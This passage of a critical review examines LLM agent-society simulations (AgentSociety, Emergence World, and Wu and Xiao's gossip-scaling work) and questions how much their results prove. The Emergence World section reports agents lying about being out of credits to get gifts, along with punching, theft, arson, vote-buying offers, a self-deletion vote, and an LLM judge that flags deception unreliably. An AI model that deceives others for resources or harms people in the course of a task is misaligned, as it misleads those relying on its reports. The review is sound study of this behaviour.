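The streets come from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and the shops and other places come from the data company SafeGraph. Agents drive, walk, call taxis and take buses that run on a timetable. A separate program keeps the economy's accounts as firms pay wages, the government taxes those wages and a bank pays interest on savings.

In Minecraft, the game kept running while an agent waited for its model to reply. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock that prevents this. Each round of agent decisions moves the city forward by 300 seconds, however long the models take, so an overloaded server delays an agent's decision but doesn't make the agent miss its turn.

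The agents also have less freedom than agents in a game. They can travel, send messages, work and spend money, and the program calculates the consequences. Other activities, such as attending a meeting or cooking lunch, seem to be mostly descriptions that the model writes. No agent could invent a tax or wall off a field, because the code already includes the tax and doesn't let agents build walls.

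Distance also matters less in AgentSociety. Agents travel through the simulated city, but they mainly talk to family, friends and colleagues through online messages. Piao and colleagues leave face-to-face meetings between agents largely to future work.

### How one agent's day is made

Each agent has a fixed profile, such as its age and education, and a status that changes, such as its savings and mood. It also has a ranked list of needs taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Hunger comes before safety, which here includes earning a living, and safety comes before company. The agent plans for its most pressing need and interrupts the plan when a more urgent need comes up.

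Piao and colleagues give an example of one agent's day. The agent, an office worker, commutes at 8 a.m., answers emails and attends a meeting. At 12:30 hunger becomes its priority, so it compares prices at a grocery store, cooks and eats. It then messages a friend, works until 6 p.m., has dinner, plays video games and goes to bed.

| Part of the day | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Age, education and other background | Profile data |
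| Plan for meeting the current need | Language model |
| Kind of place to visit | Language model |
| Which particular place | Formula and map data |
| Route, traffic and arrival time | Traffic rules |
| Whom to message and what to say | Language model |
| How much to work and spend | Language model |
| Taxes, interest, prices and wages | Economic formulas |
| Emotions and attitudes, on scales from 0 to 10 | Language model |

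The formula for choosing a place is a gravity model, which geographers use for travel. The probability that an agent at *i* goes to place *j* is

P(i → j) = (S_j / D_ij^β) ÷ (the sum of the same term over all candidate places)

where S is a place's attractiveness, D its distance and β a number that sets how much distance puts people off. Suppose that an agent wants a café and β is 2. One café has an attractiveness of 10 and is 1 km away, another has 10 and is 2 km away, and a third has 40 and is 4 km away. Their terms are 10, 2.5 and 2.5, so the agent picks the nearest one two times out of three. This saves a model call, but it also means that the agents' preference for nearby places is a built-in outcome.

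The needs list made agents more believable to human raters. In *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people to rate one simulated day on 10-point scales. The agents averaged 6.65 for plausibility and 7.28 for consistency, significantly higher than agents without the needs module. Like Smallville's evaluation, this is a test of believability, and it covers what agents do more than what they think. Their thoughts can be less believable, as when the office worker's recorded thought at bedtime is "Resource allocation efficiency impacts systemic stability."

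### Five million interactions

Piao and colleagues report simulating more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. The 5 million figure comes from an average of 492 interactions per agent per day. Of these, 466 (95 percent) are requests for information from the city map, and only about nine are messages to other agents, which amounts to about 91,000 messages a day for 10,000 agents.

The large populations appear mainly in speed tests. Piao and colleagues timed 10,000 agents over five rounds of decisions. Zhang and colleagues ran 30,000 agents on 24 GPUs, and a round representing 300 seconds took 252 on average, slightly faster than real time. That test covered ten rounds, or 50 minutes of city life, in which hardly anything social can happen. The largest population that the text of *AgentSociety* gives for a social experiment is 1,000.

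### Movement compared with 169 real people

The platform's most careful comparison with people concerns their daily movements. Zhang and colleagues simulated Beijing residents and compared them with the recorded movements and intentions of 169 real residents. They also ran the agents without the city map, so the language model had to suggest a destination and guess the distance and travel time. The comparison includes several older models, among them Act2Loc, which generates people's movements without a language model. Lower scores are better.

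| Measure | Agents with map | Agents without map | Act2Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely people move around | 0.023 | 0.427 | 0.024 |
| Places visited per day | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| Number of intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.158 | 0.131 |
| Order of intentions | 0.094 | 0.241 | 0.391 |
| Share of time per intention | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.040 |

On the two movement measures, the simpler model, Act2Loc, does practically as well as the agents. Without the map, the agents do far worse than Act2Loc, so their realistic movement depends on the map. The language model improves the order of people's intentions, where the agents beat Act2Loc by a wide margin even without the map. This is good evidence that LLM agents can produce a sensible sequence of daily activities, but little evidence about how residents influence one another.

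### Four social experiments

The comparisons in the social experiments are much weaker. The text gives the number of runs only for the basic income experiment, which had one simulation per condition.

| Experiment | Agents | Conditions | Compared with | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1,000 | One city over nine days | Records of real visits | Shape of a dip and recovery |
| Basic income | Not given | With and without payments | A cash experiment in Texas | Direction |
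| Polarization | Not given | Three kinds of discussion | The idea of echo chambers | Direction |
| Inflammatory messages | "Hundreds" | Four | Earlier research on emotional posts | Direction |

Piao and colleagues simulated residents of Columbia, South Carolina, from August 28 to September 5, 2019, and gave the agents weather updates about Hurricane Dorian. Before the storm, 70 to 90 percent of agents traveled on a given day. That fell to about 30 percent in the period labeled "landfall" and then recovered. SafeGraph's data on real visits also dipped around August 30 and recovered in early September. The researchers normalized both curves, which makes their shapes easier to compare but hides differences in level. They acknowledge that the agents differed from real people in how strongly and quickly they reacted. A single rule, that most people stay home during a hurricane warning, would produce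 much the same curve.

A more serious problem is that the "landfall" period, August 31 to September 2, ended before Dorian passed the South Carolina coast on September 5. On September 1 and 2, the storm was over the Bahamas, about 500 miles from Columbia. The period was also Labor Day weekend, so real residents may have changed their routines because of the holiday, while the agents stayed home because of the storm. In that case the simulation matched the real curve for the wrong reason, as in Epstein's example of the blindfolded Anasazi. Comparing the real data with the same weekend in other years would help settle this, as would running the simulation without a storm.

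**Basic income.** Two simulated economies had residents modeled on those of Texas. In one, every agent received $1,000 a month from step 96. Over the next 24 steps, those agents consumed more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues say this resembles the real results and validates the simulation's realism.

Higher consumption is almost a built-in outcome. Suppose an agent takes home $3,000 a month and spends 70 percent of it, or $2,100. A $1,000 payment raises its income to $4,000, and 70 percent of that is $2,800, so consumption rises by $700 without any change in the agent's behavior. In the real experiment, which Bartik and colleagues described in 2024, low-income recipients in Texas and Illinois spent roughly $300 a month more. To match that, the agent would have to cut the share it spends to 60 percent. The size of the increase is therefore the informative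 result, but Piao and colleagues discuss only its direction.

The drop in depression is a worse match. AgentSociety cites a paper on consumption and household finances, but in a companion paper on health, Miller and colleagues found that the payments did not improve recipients' mental health after the first year. The 24 simulated steps are probably months, since agents set their work and spending monthly, so a realistic simulation should have shown the benefit fading. An agent that sees an extra $1,000 in its account and then fills in a depression questionnaire may give the answer most people would expect.

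**Polarization.** Agents discussed gun control in three groups. The first talked freely, the second received persuasive messages only from their own side, and the third received them only from the other side.

| Group | Became more extreme | Became more moderate | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 39% | 33% | not reported |
| Own side only | 52% | not reported | not reported |
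| Other side only | none | 89% | 11% |

Piao and colleagues interpret the second row as an echo chamber. The gap between 39 and 52 percent is modest. It would be slightly less than two standard errors if the 100 agents in each group were independent, but they are not, because they talk to each other. There is also contrary evidence from people. During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of like-minded content that some Facebook users saw by about a third and found no measurable effect on their polarization. Piao and colleagues cite that experiment as an example of the costly research that simulations could pilot.

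The most striking result is in the last row, where every agent moved toward the other side. That would be astonishing among people arguing about gun control, but it is less surprising among AI agents, since Smallville's were also very agreeable. A more demanding test would check whether any agents resist persuasion, and which ones.

**Inflammatory messages.** This experiment used a real scandal from 2022, when a video showed a woman chained by the neck in a hut near the Chinese city of Xuzhou. Piao and colleagues gave some agents either neutral or inflammatory messages about the case. The inflammatory ones spread further and provoked stronger emotions. The team then tried two forms of moderation, using a language model to identify inflammatory messages. Suspending accounts that repeatedly sent them worked better than cutting the connection between sender and receiver.

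The researchers compared these results with earlier findings that emotional content spreads differently, not with a record of how the scandal spread. The moderation result also depends on how the two penalties work. Suppose an account has 20 contacts and the platform suspends it after three inflammatory messages. Once it has sent one to each of three contacts, suspension leaves it with no one to write to, while cutting the connections that carried those messages leaves it with 17 contacts. Suspension therefore contains the account faster, which can be predicted without a language model. With a threshold of 30 messages, the result could be reversed, so a platform using this finding would need to know how it changes with the threshold.

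In interviews afterward, agents said they had shared messages out of sympathy or a sense of duty to inform others. These explanations are no better as evidence than the "reasons" in Hyodo's logs, even though they are familiar human reasons.

The April 2026 version of *AgentSociety* adds a fifth experiment, in which six teams of researchers tried to persuade 200 agents in a simulated Beijing to travel in greener ways. On the first simulated day, each team could talk to agents, put up posters or make citywide announcements. On the second day, agents scored higher on a survey of environmental norms and produced lower emissions, and the teams that raised survey scores most also cut emissions most. Two of the survey's ten questions ask how the agent would travel, so the survey partly measures the behavior it is supposed to explain. Piao and colleagues compare the result with earlier research on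 norms, but not with a campaign in the real Beijing.

### How much a match proves

Most of these matches are only in direction. Piao and colleagues defend this in *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments*, arguing that human behavior is too random for the exact agreement that natural scientists expect, and that even experiments with real people tend to agree only in their conclusions. That is a fair reason not to demand identical numbers, but randomness is also a reason to repeat each simulation, report how much the results vary, and check whether they fall within the range that the human study found.

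A match in direction is especially weak evidence when the model's training data may already contain the answer. Piao and colleagues ran their speed tests with DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, after Dorian, the Xuzhou scandal and the Texas results. The training data of any model of that age very probably covers all three, as well as echo chambers. Even a model that can't recall a particular event can predict that people avoid hurricanes and like receiving money.

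Researchers could test this easily by asking the same model, in a single prompt, what will happen in each experiment. If it predicts an effect in the same direction as the simulation did, the simulated city has added nothing to that finding. They could also simulate cases where the obvious guess is wrong, such as the fading benefit of cash for mental health, or events that happened after the model's training ended.

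Another useful check is to run a simpler model alongside the agents, as Zhang and colleagues did for movement but not for the social experiments. The economy is an obvious place to start, because AgentSociety's agents follow the design of EconAgent, and Itkin reproduced one economic law in EconAgent with households that worked at random. *AgoraSim* (Chen, 2026) builds such comparisons into its software. It can mix LLM agents with random and rule-based ones in chosen proportions, and it runs the same scenario through matching classical models. Chen's reason is that people can too easily read the output of LLM simulations as predictions.

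### AgentSociety 2

The journal iFuture accepted the paper by Piao and colleagues in July 2026. The abstract still presents the matches as evidence that the platform captures human behavior and its mechanisms. By then, the Tsinghua group had moved on to AgentSociety 2. The AgentSociety documentation recommends the new version for new projects and keeps the original city simulator mainly for existing ones. It also lists studies that reused the first version, including a simulation of how Americans' attitudes toward China changed.

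The new version, AgentSociety 2, is more a research assistant with a simulator attached than a simulated city. Researchers build an environment from modules and can replay runs. According to the documentation, language models can act as experimental subjects and as "agent scientists" that search the literature, suggest hypotheses, design experiments and help write the paper, but meaningful insight still comes from human researchers.

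Having software set up experiments could fix some of the weaknesses of the 2025 ones, because repeated runs and extra control conditions would take less work. But if one model generates the hypothesis that echo chambers polarize people, simulates the people and interprets the results, all three steps draw on the same training text. Agreement between the hypothesis and the simulated data would then be unsurprising, and only data from real people could show whether both are wrong.

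## Emergence World: ten agents, fifteen days and five sets of models

AgentSociety's programmers fixed its taxes and wages in advance. In Emergence World, a simulated town from May 2026, the residents can vote to change the rules, add a new resident or delete an existing one, and they die if they run out of energy. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, made the town to study how agents behave when they run for weeks without supervision. Because the agents are the subject of the study and don't stand in for people, the study avoids the hardest question about AgentSociety, which is whether simulated residents act like real ones.

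*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and a first study, in which five worlds of ten agents ran for up to 15 days, compared with four hours for Project Sid. Each world used a different set of language models to run its agents. News coverage ranked the worlds, with the peaceful Claude agents at the top and the Grok agents, extinct within four days, near the bottom, but the logs support only part of that ranking.

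### Energy, credits and votes

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and it uses New York's time and weather. Agents can read real news and search the internet. They act only through more than 120 tools, which are named commands that the harness offers to the model. Some tools, like sending a message, work anywhere. Others work only in one place, so an agent has to walk to the library to do research and to the town hall to vote. The program enforces these restrictions whatever the agent says.

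At every turn, the harness gives the model a prompt with the agent's role, personality, relationships, memories and location, along with its levels of four needs (knowledge, self-care, influence and energy) on a scale from 0 to 100. Energy falls constantly, and the prompt includes a warning in capital letters that the agent will die if its energy reaches zero.

Agents can only recharge at home, and recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements at Victory Arch and vote on who deserves more credits. An agent short of credits can also ask for a gift or steal up to ten from another agent nearby.

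Any agent can draft a proposal at the town hall. If 70 percent of the agents support it, an administrator that the residents can't see, itself an LLM agent, carries it out. A proposal can add an article to the constitution, register a tool that an agent has programmed, or remove a resident.

### Five towns with the same rules

Each world had the same map, the same rules and the same ten characters, among them a risk researcher, a conflict mediator and a community anchor. Four worlds each ran on one model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four. Akkil and colleagues chose these over the vendors' flagship models to save money, and note that flagships might behave differently. Newer versions have since replaced them, and by August 2026 Kryukov and Petrov (2026) were testing Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in *Agents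 on Rails*.

The Grok agents also ran on a version of the model that doesn't reason before it answers. Itkin found that turning off reasoning considerably changed the results of a simulated economy, so this setting may partly explain what happened to the Grok world.

The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

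| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favor | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most of any world, around 55% in favor | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | None, all dead within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |
| Grok | None, all dead within about 4 days | 183 | Few | 0 |

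The table shows no clear link between crime and survival, since the most violent town kept all its residents and one of the most peaceful lost all of them. Agents can die only by running out of energy or being removed by a vote, so a punch or a fire can at most contribute to a death. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive. Their crime total was low mostly because they did so little. Crimes made up about the same share of their actions as they did for the Grok agents in the mixed world.

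Akkil and colleagues summarize each world with a label, such as "collapse" for Grok and "dysfunction" for GPT-5-mini. They define a world as collapsed if more than half of its agents stop operating before the 15 days are up. By that definition, the GPT-5-mini world and the mixed world collapsed too.

The paper and the blog post both treat the 98 percent approval in the Claude world as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. The proposer counts as a yes, so a proposal passes automatically once six other agents support it. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped at that point and up to three agents never had to take a position. Still, an agent with strong objections could have voted early, and only about seven votes in the whole run were against a proposal.

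### What the prompts had already asked for

On the first day the Claude agents passed a dozen measures, which Akkil and colleagues describe as spontaneous. The first in their published excerpt is an "inaction tax", proposed by Flora, the resource strategist. Flora's role description includes instructions to push town hall proposals for taxes and penalties, and the idea that the economy should punish inaction. Another early measure requires research claims to be testable, but the agents' starting constitution already required a verifiable artifact for every claimed discovery. A single agent following these prompts would have produced much the same laws, so the 32 new articles partly measure how well Claude follows instructions.

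The prompts also push toward violence. Agents need influence, and they are told they can restore it by having proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, or asserting "social dominance" through physical interactions, the first of which is punching. Physical violence is then described as criminal in the next sentence of the prompt. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is told to manufacture "productive conflict", including by physical confrontation. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to "take what you can." The Grok world's violence began when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later Flora, whose instructions mention destabilizing rivals, stole Anchor's credits.

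But the Claude agents had exactly the same roles and punched nobody, so the prompts can't explain the difference between the worlds. The study seems to measure how each model handles conflicting instructions. That is useful to know, since real users also give contradictory instructions, but it is narrower than a general tendency to commit crimes. Running the towns again without dominance as a source of influence, and with a mediator who tries to settle disputes, would show how much violence remains.

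### Lies in the town without crime

Punches and thefts are easy to find in the logs because each has its own tool. Lying has no tool of its own, so Akkil and colleagues had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five worlds and flag deception. They then compared each flag with the logs, including the ledger of every credit transfer. Altera did not check the job titles that GPT-4o assigned in Project Sid in this way.

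| World | Flags that the logs confirmed | Judge was wrong | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 of 29, plus 11 in declared experiments | none | none |
| Mixed | 12 of 28 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 5 of 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 4 of 8 | 4 | none |
| GPT-5-mini | no flags | – | – |

The town without crimes had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. In each, an agent falsely claimed to be poor, telling one neighbor after another something like "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1" while the ledger showed that it had credits left. In the other 11 confirmed cases, agents spread claims they knew to be false as part of experiments they had declared beforehand. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether those count as lies.

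Fewer than half of the judge's flags in the mixed world matched the logs, and fewer than a third did in the Gemini world. For example, the judge flagged an agent for fabrication when it complained that Anvil had stolen credits and committed arson, although Anvil had done both. The judge also confused mentions of crimes with new crimes. If an agent wrote in its memory that it had stolen credits, the judge could count a second theft. Its raw total for the GPT-5-mini world was 23 violations, while the company counted two crimes. The keyword search for Pastafarians in Project Sid had the same weakness, because it couldn't distinguish agents who mentioned the religion from agents who followed it.

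Judging by offers alone would also overstate the corruption in the Grok town. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but only two vote deals are confirmed in the logs across all five worlds. In one, two Grok agents traded votes without any money, and in the other the recipient returned the credits. No agent completed a bribe to harm a third party.

Even the logs need interpretation. The auditors list a claim in the mixed world about Lux, an agent that did not exist, as misinformation. But the residents had proposed creating Lux, and the town hall had marked the proposal as implemented, though for some reason Lux never appeared. The survivors wrote it a welcome letter and set up a protocol for its arrival, so an agent that spoke of Lux as real may have believed the town hall's record.

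The ranking by deception is also weaker than the finding that the Claude agents lied at all:

- One claim sent to five neighbors counts as five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude world come from about six episodes.
- The Claude agents lived much longer than the Grok agents. Eighteen confirmed cases in 15 days and four in four days are about the same daily rate.
- If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were lies, that world would have 21 cases and overtake Claude's.
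- The researchers audited only what the judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many lies it missed in each world. It may also be more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash, a model from its own family.

The timing of the lies is more interesting than their number. The judge flagged no lies in the Claude world until the tenth day, so a one-week test would have shown neither crime nor deception there. This is the study's best evidence for the company's argument that short tests miss important behavior. It also counts against the paper's claim that the outcome of each world was essentially fixed within the first week.

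### Whether agents change with their company

The mixed world was meant to show whether a model behaves differently when it shares a world with other models. It had three agents each on Gemini and Grok and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. The percentages are violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
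| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The drop in Grok's violation rate is the only big change. The three Grok agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed world and would have committed about 105 violations at their old rate, but they committed ten, nine of them by Blackbox. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the "low-violation majority" around the Grok agents restrained them, but elsewhere in the paper they praise the Claude agents for staying productive among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the headcount better, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations.

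There are at least two other explanations for the drop. The first is the agents' roles. In the mixed world, Grok ran the scientist, the toolmaker and Blackbox, while Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, who were heavily involved in the first fights in the Grok world. Comparing those three Grok agents with all ten in the Grok world confuses the effect of living alongside other models with the effect of the roles. Comparing the same three characters in both worlds would help, and rotating models through the roles over several runs would be better still.

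The second is that a punch in the Grok world usually led to another punch, so a Grok agent that punches someone who walks away commits one violation instead of starting a chain of ten. This would be a real effect of the other agents on its behavior, and it would matter to anyone who deploys agents in groups, but it would not require the agent to adopt anybody's norms.

More attention went to Emergence AI's claim that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" among other models, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, against Flora on the tenth day. By then Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

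In the all-Claude world, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At its mixed-world rate of 3 in 4,122, the expected number would be 1.3, and there would be none about a quarter of the time. The other nine Claude agents in the all-Claude world also committed none, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Kade's three violations in the mixed world were all part of a single quarrel, and nobody in the all-Claude world had set Kade's house on fire. Retaliation fits the record better than drift, which should have built up gradually and reached victims other than the arsonist.

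A direct test would be to burn down Kade's home in an all-Claude town. If Kade also steals from the culprit there, the theft depends on the provocation rather than on the presence of other models. The platform is built to stage such shocks, including an agent going rogue.

The deception audit is evidence against the claim that the mixed world corrupted Claude. Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies in their own world and none in the mixed one, where the judge flagged them four times, each time by mistake. But the mixed world had only two Claude agents, one of which committed three violations, and this is too little evidence to conclude that the company of Gemini and Grok made Claude either more honest or worse.

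Akkil says in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that behavior cascades, so an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the hour, and the same happens with crime. This is a better hypothesis to test than corruption, because hugs are frequent enough to count. The test would have to account for agents that hug because they are at the same party, not because they were hugged.

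### One town, three crime totals

Crimes in the mixed world total 600 in the judge's raw count, 352 in the company's post and 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent.

The 600 is the easiest to explain, because the judge also counted lies, failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes. The gap between 352 and 237 has no published explanation. The lower count doesn't seem to come from a stricter definition, because its 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons include Kade's threat, which isn't on the company's list of crimes. The paper also gives Flora's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another, but counting every fire twice would add only 55 to the 237 and leave 60 crimes unaccounted for. Akkil and colleagues have released the logs, so somebody could recount. Until then, 237 is the better number to quote, because it comes with the names of the agents and the types of violation.

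The crime curve for the mixed world rises steeply and then flattens, which the paper interprets as saturation or as restraint emerging within the population. The blog post mentions a simpler reason, that seven of the ten agents died.

The press repeated the post's totals. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported them in Fortune under a headline calling Claude the safest, and quoted nobody from outside the company. Shaastra wrote that the Claude agents "stayed honest" on their own, which the ledger contradicts. In November, Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, still reported 683 crimes for Gemini and 183 for Grok, and suggested that commercial models might ignore rules about pornographic material just as readily. The experiment provides no evidence about that. *Emergence coverage*, Emergence AI's list of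 press articles, includes 47 about the study and another 42 about a sequel in September 2026. Bloomberg covered the sequel under the headline "AI Agents Lied, Stole in Simulated Experiment, Researchers Say".

### One published run per world

Akkil and colleagues are more careful than most of this coverage. They say their results are illustrations, not causal claims, and don't rank the models. They ran each configuration several times but report one representative run, saying that the numbers varied while the overall character of each world stayed the same. They don't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. If the mixed world ended with three survivors in one run and eight in another, its place in the table would mean little. Each run gives only one observation of a society, so publishing the survivors and crimes from every run would strengthen the study more than adding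 another model.

The paper also lists the fixed population as a limitation. Every world had the same ten characters, so the study can't show what would happen in a town of 50, or in a town of ten that didn't include Flora.

The paper sometimes goes further than these caveats allow. It says that a high crime count under identical rules shows that the tendency comes from the model and not from the environment. One run per world can't establish that, particularly with a prompt that rewards dominance. The model and the environment could easily interact, so Grok might be violent in this town and peaceful in another.

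Adam Binksmith takes a more modest view of this kind of research. He co-founded AI Digest, the nonprofit behind AI Village, where 15 agents had been working together for four hours a day for more than a year. He told Shaastra that it is "like creating an ecosystem that an anthropologist can go into and study", and doesn't present it as a controlled experiment. Emergence World is designed as an experiment, with one factor varied and the rest held constant, but its results so far are closer to field observations. These can still be valuable, and the false claims of poverty are a good example, because nobody seems to have set out to look for them.

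### Arson as an item on a menu

An agent in Emergence World can commit arson without materials or planning by choosing *arson_building* from a menu that also includes a tool for hugging somebody. According to the command's description, the building will burn for four hours, during which nobody can enter, and an agent should use the command "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

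A fire has consequences under the town's rules, because agents can recharge only at home and one whose house is burning can't recharge for four hours. But we can't tell from the number of arsons why an agent chose the command. The model may have been writing a story about a vengeful resident, which the word "character" somewhat encourages. It may have been trying to keep a rival out of the library. Or it may have been following the section of the prompt headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", where agents are told that passive agents lose energy faster. Akkil and colleagues say they included such tools to create genuine moral dilemmas, but an agent faces a dilemma only if the model treats the fire as more than a move in a game.

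The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the fires and thefts as realized harm to "virtual communities and property" without addressing this question. The same question applies to the "self-deletion" in its title. Mira voted for a town hall proposal to remove itself and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Verdict, the company called it the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate, but in the program it was a vote by a model that had been playing a character for days.

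Changing the words would help separate these possibilities. The researchers could rename the command to *close_building*, keep its effects and see whether Flora uses it as often. If Flora's fires continued under the new name, they would look more like a tactic than a role. The researchers could also keep the name and remove the hint about revenge. The earlier study of agents on a grid with scarce energy found that milder words for killing made little difference, so the labels may matter less than one would expect.

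The labels also limit what a clean record proves. The Claude agents never chose any of the three crimes in their own world, but each crime comes with a notice that it is illegal. An agent working in a real office gets no such notice, and any harm it did would be through ordinary tools, such as an email with a false claim in it. The closest behavior in Emergence World is an agent with credits telling its neighbors that it has none, which the Claude agents did repeatedly.

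## Gossip in groups of 8 and 64: why a social mechanism can fail in a larger population

If someone reran Emergence World with 50 or 500 residents and a pattern disappeared, there would be at least three possible reasons. The agents might respond differently, the information behind the pattern might no longer reach them, or the measure might mean something different at the new size. For example, if each agent independently accepts a rule with a probability of 99 percent, the chance that everyone accepts it is 92 percent in a group of 8 but 53 percent in a group of 64, even though each agent is just as willing.

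Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, try to distinguish these reasons before anyone runs the large simulation.

### Exposure times response

They start from an equation for the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip, in a population of N agents:

E(N) = Σ q_j(N) × Δ_j(N) + interactions

E is the difference between a population with the mechanism and the same population without it. Each j is a pathway by which information reaches a decision, q is the pathway's exposure, and Δ is how much one exposure changes a decision. The last term covers effects the pathways have only in combination, for example if gossip worked only on agents who had also met the offender.

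One of Wu and Xiao's own simulations uses no language model, only agents with fixed rules that can give something to a partner or keep it. The agents' giving rates are spread evenly between 40 and 90 percent, so on average they give 65 percent of the time. An agent that holds a bad report about its partner gives only a fifth as often, or 13 percent of the time on average. Exposure to a bad report therefore changes the average giving rate by 0.13 − 0.65 = −0.52 at any population size.

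| How a report spreads | Population | Exposure | Exposure × −0.52 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim tells four random agents | 10 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| The victim tells four random agents | 1,000 | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| A public record shows it to everyone | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.93 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

The agents are equally harsh in all three rows. Gossip stops working in the large population because agents have heard something about their partner in only 1.3 percent of decisions. A public record fixes this without changing the agents.

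The effect is negative because gossip in this simulation only punishes. The agents' generosity is fixed, so none of them learn to behave better. A mechanism can still change behavior in a large population without improving it.

### Partners who meet again

Reciprocity, like gossip, depends on exposure. In a simulation by Wu and Xiao, some agents always keep, while others copy what their current partner did to them last time, if they remember it. Agents meet random partners and remember their last 20 encounters. Once its memory is full, an agent remembers its current partner about two times in three in a group of 20, but only about two times in five in a group of 40. Cooperation collapsed between those two sizes, and came back when Wu and Xiao gave the agents fixed partners.

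In contrast, about a tenth of the agents who dealt only with their two neighbors on a ring cooperated, and this share was the same in populations from 10 to 100,000. Wu and Xiao argue that we should expect this stability. If agents only perceive and affect others within a certain distance, events far enough away can't influence them before the run ends. On a ring where influence travels two places per round, a run of 50 rounds should look the same to each agent in any population above roughly 200.

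When a game town grows by adding neighborhoods that have little contact with each other, the extra agents mostly repeat what the first ones did. Adding more strangers to the same streets instead makes agents meet each partner less often, which weakens mechanisms that rely on familiarity.

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, measured how distance limits exposure in an embodied environment. In 30 runs, 26 agents stood along an 80-meter lane, with four panicking agents at one end. Agents could see up to 8 meters and hear a scream from up to 20 meters away. Of those within 12 meters of the panic, 97 percent became alarmed at some point, compared with 15 percent at the far end. In a longer lane, a smaller share of all agents would presumably become alarmed, though each agent would be just as easy to frighten.

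### Why reach times lifetime sets the limit

In the gossip simulation, agents keep something in about 35 percent of encounters when gossip has little effect. Each time, the victim tells four others, and a report lasts ten rounds on average. At any moment, about 0.35 × 4 × 10 = 14 agents hold a report about any given agent, regardless of population. In a town of 1,000, the chance that an agent's next partner holds a report about it is therefore 1.4 percent, close to the measured 1.3. In a town of 100, it would be about 14 percent.

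Telling eight agents instead of four would double the 14, and so would making reports last twice as long. The population at which gossip fails should therefore be proportional to reach times lifetime. Wu and Xiao varied the reach from 1 to 10 agents and the lifetime from 5 to 20 rounds, and recorded the population at which exposure fell below a fixed level. On a logarithmic scale, where a slope of 1 means exact proportionality, the fitted slope was 1.00 (interval 0.97 to 1.04). Two systems with different reach and lifetime but the same product of the two failed at the same population, about 63.

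That was their second attempt. In the first, each agent could hold only 20 reports, and the slope was 0.245, which failed the test they had set in advance. Their explanation is that new reports push out old ones, so when a victim tells more agents, every report is forgotten sooner. This is plausible, but in the second attempt they both removed the memory limit and changed how they defined failure, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

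Random partners and unlimited memory almost guarantee the slope of 1, so it confirms that the code matches the arithmetic. The method is useful because a researcher can read reach and lifetime from a program before running it. But the formula leaves out gossip that listeners pass on. If each listener tells more than one other agent on average, the message's reach can grow with the population. The vocabulary of Pastafarianism in Project Sid probably spread partly this way.

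### Ten sanctions and then none

The code shows what information a language-model agent receives, but not whether the agent uses it. Wu and Xiao therefore measured the response one decision at a time. Their prompt describes an exchange in which an agent can give up 1 credit so that its partner gets 3, and the agent's goal is to finish with as many credits as possible. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the agents gave when they knew nothing about their partner, and none gave after reading a note that the partner had earlier kept its credit instead of giving. The same note about a third participant had no effect, so the agents were reacting to the partner's record and not just to bad news.

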